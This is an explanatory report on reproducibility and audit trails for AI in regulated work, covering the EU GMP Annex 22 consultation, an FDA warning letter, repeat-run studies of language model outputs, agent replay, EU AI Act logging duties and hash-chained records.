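The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), in comments submitted on the last day of the consultation, wanted manufacturers to be free to use dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if they evaluated them rigorously and justified the risk. It objected that the draft sorts applications into critical and non-critical, when risk is a matter of degree, and pointed to existing international guidance with three levels of impact. It also complained that the draft does not define "direct impact", on which its scope depends. Without a definition, a cautious company might treat nearly everything as critical and give up on useful tools.

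ISPE's objection about definitions is hard to answer. A language model that drafts a summary of a deviation for an investigator does not release a batch, but the investigator may miss whatever the summary leaves out. It is unclear whether that counts as a direct impact. ISPE is less convincing about what should replace the ban. It suggests assessing generative models on relevance and coherence, among other measures, but a relevant, coherent report can still contain an invented temperature reading.

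In many of its other comments, ISPE asked regulators to state what they expect and leave out how to achieve it. It would have cut most of the instructions on keeping test data separate. This approach would keep the annex current for longer but give inspectors less to check. IFPMA also called the wording prescriptive and restrictive, and warned that other countries might adopt it through PIC/S. *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the Finnish life-science consortium LifeFactFuture, opposed "blanket bans" and favoured case-by-case evaluation.

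If regulators relax the ban, much will depend on human review. The draft already lets a manufacturer test a model less when a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then describe that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records. In some cases, those records must cover a review of every output. ISPE objected to reviewing every output and preferred automated monitoring that sends anomalies to experts. The packaging case gives some support to ISPE's position, since people had approved every rating and only the combined figures revealed the error.

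Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it thoroughly, a habit known as automation bias. IFPMA thinks it may be more common with language models because their output seems human. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can spot particular faults, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He would then approve each reviewer only for a named system, version and use, and reassess them if any of these changed. The vial factory could test its reviewers in a similar way by putting vials it knows are cracked in the undecided tray.

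### The workshop and the annex's status

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. According to notes published by EMA (2026), trade associations again asked regulators for a way to use generative AI in critical applications at a meeting in February 2026, and the regulators took no position. The agency then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1. Experts presented evidence in public on the first day, and the annex's drafting group reviewed it in private on the second.

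EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page on the event, shows that the agency was now asking how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether guardrails could reliably prevent, detect or contain fabricated data. Guardrails are controls around a model, such as software that blocks a report if its figures don't match the laboratory's database. The agency also asked about guardrails that a cloud supplier controls, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), all six topics have presenters from industry or professional associations. These groups know the factories well, but many of their members also want the ban lifted. The agency had invited academics and regulators too.

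The agency gathered evidence on guardrails, and Drapeau infers from this that it intends to reconsider the ban. That is plausible, but the agency has said only that it is still considering the results of the consultation.

Annex 22 was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. Pharmaceutical Online described it as one on November 4. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) set a target of giving the European Commission a final text by the end of the year, and scheduled a meeting of the group for November 25 and 26. Even if the inspectors meet that target, the Commission still has to publish the annex. Until it does, the ban on generative AI is a proposal, though Annex 11 and the other GMP rules already apply.

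### The Purolea warning letter

In the United States, the FDA has already warned a manufacturer that relied on AI for its GMP documents. Its letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed a three-day inspection in October 2025 of a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each batch. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with GMP.

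The company had also sold its products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and the company had not tested finished products for harmful microbes.

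The FDA did not tell the company to stop using AI, but if production resumes and AI helps with GMP work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The company had already stopped production, but the agency still wanted to know how it would verify the products on the market. It also advised the owner to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. A lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not read the letter as opposition to AI. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

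The case is poor evidence about how AI performs in a well-run factory, because the investigator also found insects and filth, and the company would have been in serious trouble even if a person had written every document. But it does show that a human reviewer can check a specification line by line and still miss a requirement that the agent left out, unless they know the rules or have a separate list of them. A deterministic agent could have made the same omission, leaving out process validation every time.

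## Repeat-run tests of small and large language models

The draft European rule for medicine makers would require identical outputs from identical inputs in critical work. Language models, as companies usually run them, often fail that test. The wording of an answer may change between runs, and sometimes the answer itself changes. The causes include a setting that operators choose, the way servers do arithmetic, and changes to the documents or the model. In November 2025, two researchers at IBM measured the variation on financial tasks and advised banks to prefer small models for regulated work. Later evidence only partly supports that advice.

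### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model's probabilities for the next fragment of text, or token, come from scores called logits:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "approve" with a logit of 2 and "refuse" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so a random draw picks "refuse" about one time in four. At 0.2, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. At zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding. An operator can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

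Slight variations in the logits often make greedy decoding produce different text across runs, when it should produce the same text every time. Computers store most of a model's numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token.

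The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, which is much faster than handling them one by one. When the batch is small, some of the chip's cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that a typical server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests. But users don't control what others send, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is.

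These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In a test reported in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280 of an answer. A different token then had the highest score, and the text diverged from there. Batching is not the only cause of such variation, because the request was alone on the chip and the change came from a standard software routine.

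Hardware also affects the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. Storing the numbers at higher precision removed nearly all of the variation.

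Outputs can also vary for reasons unrelated to the arithmetic. Many business systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. If someone updates the store, or two passages tie in the search ranking and swap places, the model receives a different prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists silent updates to a rented model as a cause. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help with either problem.

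### The IBM study

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three tasks. In one, the models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, with citations. In another, they wrote short client messages in a fixed format with a prescribed disclaimer. In the last, they turned plain English requests into queries in SQL, a database language. The researchers ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs.

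The researchers compared outputs by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. Turning "$1.00m" into "$1.05m" takes one substitution in six characters, so the normalized distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. Two outputs counted as identical only if the distance was zero, so either an extra comma or a wrong figure prevented a match. A separate measure tracked changes in citations and numbers.

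Most of the model names include the model's size in billions of weights, and the study put Mistral Medium at more than 40 billion. At temperature zero, the shares of identical outputs were as follows.

| Model | Served by | Document questions | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ollama, on a local machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
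| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, consistency on document questions fell to 56% for Qwen, 88% for Granite and 25% for Mistral Medium. All the models except GPT-OSS-120B still wrote identical database queries every time. A query has far fewer reasonable wordings than an account of Citigroup's main risks, so restricting what a model can write probably makes its output easier to reproduce.

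Khatchadourian and Franco sorted the models into tiers by size. They recommended the 7–8 billion parameter models for all regulated tasks and gave GPT-OSS-120B their own label of "non-compliant". The Financial Stability Board guidance they quote calls for consistent and traceable decisions, which a bank could arguably provide without producing identical text on every run.

### Whether size explains the difference

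The figure of 12.5% means 2 runs out of 16. The study gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.125, *n* = 16 and *z* = 1.96, the range is 3.5% to 36%. For a model with all 16 runs identical, it is 80.6% to 100%. A model that departs from its usual answer one time in ten would have a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of giving that answer 16 times in a row. IBM's *Research Papers*, a later summary of the project, lists Qwen2.5-7B at 93.75% on document questions at temperature zero, which would be 15 runs out of 16 rather than the paper's 16.

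Still, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 2 and 16, though it is less clear whether size caused it. Each of the five models came from a different family, so the study never compared a small and a large version of the same design. Qwen ran on a local machine, while the others ran on IBM's cloud, where their requests may have shared batches with other customers' requests. Granite was perfectly consistent there, so the cloud alone does not explain the gap. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Longer text has more near-ties where two runs can diverge, and the 2025 study of numerical causes found that reasoning models varied more than others.

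In other tests, consistency doesn't decline steadily as models get larger. IBM's *Output Drift in Financial LLMs Workshop* describes an outside rerun by Paul Merrison of FINOS, an open-source finance group. Mistral-7B was 33% consistent on document questions, less than half the score of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, while Gemma2-9B reached 100%. Merrison concluded that consistency depends on the model rather than its size. However, IBM now lists GPT-OSS-20B as fully consistent, which favours the smaller model within one family, although different serving software could also explain that result.

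In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the software and chips the same and changed only how busy the server was. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems for a model with 30 billion weights and on 484 for one with 70 billion. The final answers changed on 33 and 16 problems, respectively. This is evidence against a simple rule that smaller models are more consistent, but it doesn't show that larger ones are, because the two models also came from different families.

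The most direct evidence comes from Thinking Machines Lab, whose researchers asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the server's calculations with ones that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

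A model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B became perfectly repeatable on a single prompt with no change to its architecture or weights. This makes the serving software a more likely cause of inconsistency than size, although Khatchadourian and Franco had suggested that inconsistency in very large models comes from their architecture. Nobody has shown that the same fix would work for GPT-OSS-120B on IBM's cloud.

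Small models have a practical advantage because a bank can run one on an ordinary machine, keep the version fixed and control which other requests are processed in the same batch. It could do the same with GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, but would need more expensive hardware. Either way, an auditor should ask for repeat runs on the bank's own deployment. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks and found that none was consistent on all of them (*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*).

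### The price of identical outputs

Thinking Machines Lab's method, batch-invariant computation, makes the software add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. To add 1,000 entries, ordinary software might use four blocks of 250 on a quiet server and a single block on a busy one, while batch-invariant software might always use three blocks of 256 and one of 232. It therefore cannot switch to whichever arrangement is fastest at the time. Generating 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

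Two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, now have repeatable modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's in the same month as the Thinking Machines article. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the normal settings, with some of the worst delays on servers whose queues kept growing. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that when one request needs a repeatable result, every request in its batch has to use the slower calculations, which cut the server's output by 56% in the paper's example.

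Several proposals from 2026 reduce the slowdown caused by making output repeatable. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, checks it against a fixed calculation and redoes any part that differs. Detent looks for the few choices in the serving software that depend on the batch and fixes only those, which adds 4% to 17% to the time per token. BlockLock protects only selected requests by giving each a fixed position in a batch of fixed dimensions. One version of BlockLock was less than 1% slower than ordinary batching in the same software.

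BlockLock's approach suits a business that needs repeatability for only some outputs. A bank, for example, might want to reproduce a credit memo but not the draft of an internal email. Qi and colleagues also tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function, and two of the calls changed with the make-up of the batch. That is only about 1%, but a changed call could make a different payment or open a different customer's file.

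BlockLock and Detent guarantee identical outputs only on the same hardware, with the same software and settings. BlockLock also needs the same batch size. If a bank replaces its chips in 2028, it may no longer be able to reproduce its outputs from 2026, even if it has kept the model and every prompt.

### Checking which model a provider ran

A bank that rents a model also has to trust that the provider ran the version it named rather than a cheaper one. If the software is repeatable, someone else with the model and the same set-up can rerun the request and check whether the results match exactly. Xin and colleagues list EigenAI as a system that audits providers by rerunning requests, and Hawkeye as one that reproduces a graphics chip's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. They also name two methods, TOPLOC and DiFR, that work even when the original calculation was not repeatable.

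A check of this kind has to tolerate small numerical differences while catching large ones. Suppose a provider says it produced a 500-token answer by greedy decoding. The checker feeds the answer into a trusted copy of the model and looks at which token that copy ranks first at each position. If 498 tokens match and the other two were nearly tied with the top-ranked token, rounding can explain the difference. If 60 tokens were far down the ranking, the provider probably ran another model or used other settings.

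The checker needs the model's weights to do this. Usually only the provider has the weights of a proprietary model, so a bank would have to negotiate white-box access for an independent examiner.

### Replaying an agent

An agent's final decision can stay the same while the steps behind it change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared 2,957 recorded runs on invented cases of suspicious transactions and faulty financial data. On the faulty-data cases, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B, the model IBM listed as fully consistent, made the same decision in all eight runs in 86% of the transaction cases and 84% of the data cases.

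The number of runs affects these percentages. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times and the local ones eight times, so the hosted models had fewer chances to give different answers.

In one case, a trade had a negative price. Sonnet's recorded decision was to quarantine the trade in all three runs, but only the first record includes a call to bring in a human. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. Some of the recorded decisions may also not be Sonnet's own, because the test software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's text.

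To replay an agent, the auditor has to choose what to hold fixed. If the agent consults live databases again, a customer's risk rating may have changed since the first run, and a different decision may then be correct. The auditor can supply the saved responses instead, but then needs a rule for any request the agent didn't make the first time, because it will have no saved response.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, repeated the comparison with newer models and fuller records. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 cases three times. Their decisions agreed in 94–95% of usable runs, but their complete paths, including what they sent to each tool and what came back, agreed in only 45–52%. Some differences were trivial, such as a reworded note to a human reviewer, but others changed the evidence the model saw. In one case, Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes using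 slightly different terms across runs. It found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases in two runs and nothing in the other run, but escalated the case all three times.

Records can also agree because they all omit the same information. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each record of 48 runs by two small models, then tried deleting all of the calls. The records still matched one another perfectly. A second log, written by the software that carried out the calls, revealed every deletion. An auditor should therefore compare an agent's record with an independent one before relying on agreement between its runs.

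### Consistent and wrong

One of the prompts in the IBM study asked for the total amount for "region = NA" between two dates. Suppose "NA" means North America, where transactions came to $4.2 million, but a model interprets it as "not available". It writes a query for transactions with no region, which returns $310,000. If it writes the same query in all 16 runs, its edit distance is zero and its consistency is 100%, even though every answer is wrong.

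Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. Their database task included a separate check that totals fell within 5% of known values, which would have caught this mistake, but the consistency score alone would have put the model in the top tier. In the DFAH-Bench tests, models deciding whether to authorise a banking action also sometimes repeated a decision that conflicted with the rules written for the test.

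A model's wording can vary without making it less accurate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the 30-billion-parameter model changed its text on 60% of the problems as the load varied, but its overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The final answer changed on 33 problems, which hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know how often the model is right but matters more to someone whose case is among them.

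### When a stored output is enough

For many audit questions, a stored output is at least as useful as a repeated run. If a customer disputes what a bank's system told her in March, the record of that answer settles the dispute, provided the audit trail can show that nobody altered it. Asking the question again shows only what the system produces now, and the documents it draws on may have changed since March. Stored outputs are also enough for evaluation, such as checking old summaries against the companies' accounts.

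An auditor needs to rerun the model if she doubts the record, as with the vial photographs, or wants to know whether changing a single input, such as an applicant's age, changes the output. If the model's outputs vary even when the input stays the same, one run at each age is weak evidence. She might need 50 runs at each age to see whether the refusal rate really differs.

Repeated runs can also show that a decision was arbitrary. Suppose a bank's language model refused a customer a refund, and the auditor submits the same complaint 20 more times at the bank's normal settings. She gets 13 refusals and 7 refunds. The stored record of the refusal was accurate, but it didn't show that the decision could easily have gone the other way. A repeatable system would have refused all 20 times. To find out whether its decision could change just as easily, the auditor would have to vary details that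 shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the complaint or the order of the documents.

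## Audit trails for language models under the EU AI Act

A language model's stored answer is far more useful to an auditor if the company has also kept the documents, prompt and model version used to produce it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to keep some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these systems have sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Others are safety components of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

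The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. An employer that leases a hiring tool is a deployer, and the tool's vendor is the provider.

### What the Act requires

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build automatic logging into the system |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including how to use the logs |
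| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation for 10 years |
| 19 | Provider | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Oversee and monitor the system, and keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people affected |

According to *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider follow the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

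Every other provider has to work out what to log. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* translates Article 12 into engineering terms: a log of each use, versions of the datasets, records of training experiments, and an identifier that links a model to the process that made it. If the provider of a hiring tool logged only times and error codes, the log could help detect a malfunction, but nobody could use it to reconstruct how the tool came to reject an applicant.

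Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer could therefore object to receiving logs full of unexplained codes.

activemind.legal's *Article 18* sets a ten-year retention period for technical documentation, quality management files and the declaration that the system complies with the Act, while activemind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. Two years after a company rejects a job applicant, a regulator could therefore still learn how the provider designed the hiring tool, but perhaps not what the tool did with that applicant. The retention period for logs must also suit the system's purpose, and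 a company that expects complaints after a year has good reason to keep its logs for longer than the minimum.

Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months under the European Commission's *Article 26*, and financial institutions must keep them with their other regulatory records. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of this oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what they can decide, when they should intervene, whom they then contact, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

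Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, an employer might tell a rejected job applicant that the software ranked her 40th out of 52, mostly for lack of experience, and that the recruiter read only the top 20 applications. To say this honestly, the employer needs a record of which applications the recruiter read.

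BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to an explanation is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and because the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already contains an equivalent right.

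### New dates and late standards

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for systems in Annex I products. It did not change the wording of the articles on logs and explanations. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems now start in December 2027. Until then, an applicant who wants an explanation probably has to rely on the GDPR or national law.

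The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal. A logging standard could settle which events and fields are enough to record. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on such a standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which European standards bodies planned to adopt. Under the amendment, the European Commission must have standards or other support ready in time for the new dates. It must also publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after release by September 2, 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

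If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably be a significant change, while correcting a typo in its prompt would not. A provider that wants to rely on this exception therefore needs a dated record of its changes, even though it may not yet have to keep logs.

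### Intended purpose

The Act controls task scope through a system's "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a vendor writes in its manual that its software "formats CVs" but promises on its website to "find your ten best candidates", it has described a tool that ranks applicants and can't avoid the hiring rules by pointing to the manual.

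Many other parts of the Act depend on the provider's description of the system's intended purpose. Logs must provide traceability appropriate to that purpose, and companies must keep them for a period appropriate to it. An unplanned change is a substantial modification if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A provider that states the purpose precisely gives an auditor something to test, as does the bank that writes down what its language model may do.

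Suppose an insurer uses a general language model to help staff with home insurance claims. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention claims handling, so this assistant is probably not high-risk. If the insurer then uses the same model to suggest health insurance premiums for individual applicants, the new purpose is likely to make the system high-risk.

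Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. The insurer would then have to build in logging, write the technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate. Under the amendment, this can include supplying documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The insurer should check the vendor's terms for such a clause before it starts building, because the clause could leave it responsible for a system it cannot fully document.

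The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. For a company with a general-purpose model, though, the harder task may be finding out what its staff use it for.

### A trail for one insurance claim

The home claims assistant should have a good audit trail whether or not the Act requires one. Suppose a homeowner, who must pay the first €250 of any claim, claims €3,218 for a ceiling ruined by water. The assistant searches the insurer's documents and recommends paying €2,968. The claims handler thinks half the damage was already there, so she approves €1,359.

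The insurer could record the claim like this:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input | Claim form, photographs, plumber's report and time received |
| Retrieved documents | Name, version and exact passages, in the order the model received them |
| Prompt | Version of the template, and the full text after the software filled it in |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature, seed, length limit and software versions |
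| Output | Full text of the recommendation and the time |
| Human decision | Name of the handler, what she saw, her decision, her reason and the time |
| Result | Amount paid and letter sent |

The retrieved passages are easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant quoted an exclusion from the 2024 policy that the insurer removed when the customer renewed in 2026. An auditor who saw only the claim and the output might conclude that the model invented the exclusion. The stored passage would show that the model copied it correctly from an outdated document, so the insurer needs to fix its document store.

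Vendors often let customers request a model by a general name that always points to the newest version. A log that contains only this name may not show which version produced an answer in March. The insurer should ask for a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and record the version that the vendor's server reports with each answer. If the log also records the settings, an auditor can try to reproduce the output, though server load or new hardware may change the result.

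Changes to the assistant affect many claims at once, so they need their own records. Suppose a developer adds "look carefully for earlier damage" to the prompt template on March 3. The record should contain the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the tests the developer ran, the name of the manager who approved the change and the time it took effect. If the assistant recommended refusing 11% of claims in February and 17% in March, an auditor can check whether the increase began with the new template. She can also ask the manager whether the tests had shown a similar increase. If she has only the latest template, she may never connect the increase to the change in wording.

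### The hash chain and its limits

The insurer now has to show that nobody has altered these records since staff and software wrote them. A hash function turns any text or file into a short checksum, called a hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here *H* is the hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value, *h*(0). A toy version adds seven times the previous hash to the amount in each record and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 200, the claim of €3,218 gives 7 × 200 + 3,218 = 4,618, so its hash is 618.

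The customer complains about the reduced payment. A manager changes the assistant's recommendation in the log from €2,968 to €1,359 to make it look as if the handler followed it.

| Record | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | €3,218 | 618 | €3,218 | 618 |
| Recommendation | €2,968 | 294 | €1,359 | 685 |
| Handler's decision | €1,359 | 417 | €1,359 | 154 |
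| Payment | €1,359 | 278 | €1,359 | 437 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 685 for the recommendation, but the log contains 294, so she knows something has changed. If the manager also replaces 294 with 685, the next hash no longer matches. To hide the change, he has to rewrite every later hash, which changes the last one from 278 to 437.

He may well be able to do that if he controls the whole log. The insurer therefore needs to regularly give the latest hash to someone he doesn't control, such as its external auditor or a timestamping service. The auditor would then have 278 in her files and could see that it doesn't match the manager's 437. An outside copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the most recent records, which the log alone wouldn't show because the shorter chain is still valid.

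The toy function would be useless in practice because changing the recommendation to €1,968 would leave the hash at 294. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash and is designed to make finding a different record with the same hash infeasible.

Even a perfect chain protects only what the software or staff originally wrote. The chain will still verify if the assistant retrieved four passages and the software logged three, or if the handler wrote that she had examined the photographs but never opened them. As with an agent's log, an independent record can reveal some of the gaps. If the insurer's bank made 4,210 claim payments in June and the trail contains 4,196, there are 14 payments to investigate. Checking whether a record is true takes other evidence, such as the image server's log of who opened the photographs.

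### The January 2026 design

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a general design for audit trails. They argue that developers' tools already record much about training runs and software versions, but often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. Model cards and similar documents describe a system only at one moment. The proposed trail covers both technical events and approvals, from the choice of model or training data to incidents after release.

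The design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of software called emitters record events such as the start of fine-tuning, a test result, a new prompt template or a triggered guardrail. People add records of approvals, formal statements and "risk waivers", which allow a temporary or limited exception to a control. The second layer stores these records in a hash chain that users can add to but not edit. In the third, auditors verify the chain, filter it by model or deployment, and export the parts they need. The system can also log who looked at which evidence.

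Every record has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own requirements, such as an approval record before any deployment. Software could then check thousands of changes and list the deployments that broke this rule.

Ojewale and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a small open-source Python library. With a few added lines, a common training program writes records to the log, and another component logs requests to a model in use. Managers can enter approvals through a simple command-line program. A verifier recalculates the SHA-256 hashes and reports the first record that doesn't match.

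The library shows that a programmer can assemble such a trail from ordinary parts. There was no field test, so it does not show how well the trail works in a company. The paper describes the extra workload as modest but gives no measurements. It works through two invented incidents. In one, a bank's assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which version and template were in use and who approved them, but the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice.

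The demonstration's hash chain also has no digital signatures or outside copies, although the full design allows for both. Someone who controls the file, such as the claims manager, could therefore rewrite the entire chain.

Many companies will start from logs they already collect with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for following a request through several programs. Each step, called a span, has its own identifier, its parent's identifier, and start and end times. For the ceiling claim, one span might cover the document search and another the call to the language model. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature and the amount of text processed. An auditor can then compare logs from different vendors without learning each one's terms.

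OpenTelemetry mainly helps engineers find faults and delays, so its usual settings may not suit an auditor. Companies often keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is fine for finding a slow server but not for investigating a particular customer's claim. Recording the text of prompts and outputs is optional, partly because it may contain personal data. The conventions for model calls don't include a hash chain or cover a manager's approval of a new template. An insurer could use OpenTelemetry to collect technical events, then add approval records and a tamper-evident store.

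### Evidence in three companies

Few insurers build the whole assistant themselves. More often, a software vendor builds it on a language model that it rents from another company, so three firms hold parts of the evidence:

| Company | What it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| Model maker | Weights, exact model version, server settings, training records |
| Software vendor | Prompt templates, search settings, guardrails, test results, approvals of new releases |
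| Insurer | Claims, policies, handlers' decisions, payments, complaints |

If the vendor changes the template and the model maker updates its servers on the same day, the insurer may notice that refusals have risen, but it cannot tell from its own records which change caused the increase.

The Act only partly solves this problem. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must each keep the logs they control, so a deployer whose logs are all on the vendor's servers may have none to keep. The model maker may not be the provider of the high-risk system, in which case Article 19's duty to keep logs does not apply to it. Instead, Article 25 requires the provider and each supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The European Union added breaches of these duties to the list of those that can lead to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source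 components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

A useful contract would be more specific than the Act. It could require the vendor to attach the insurer's claim number to every record, report the model and template versions with each answer, give notice before changing either, and hand over all logs if the contract ends. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still save its own copies of the full prompt, the retrieved passages and the output if the software shows them.

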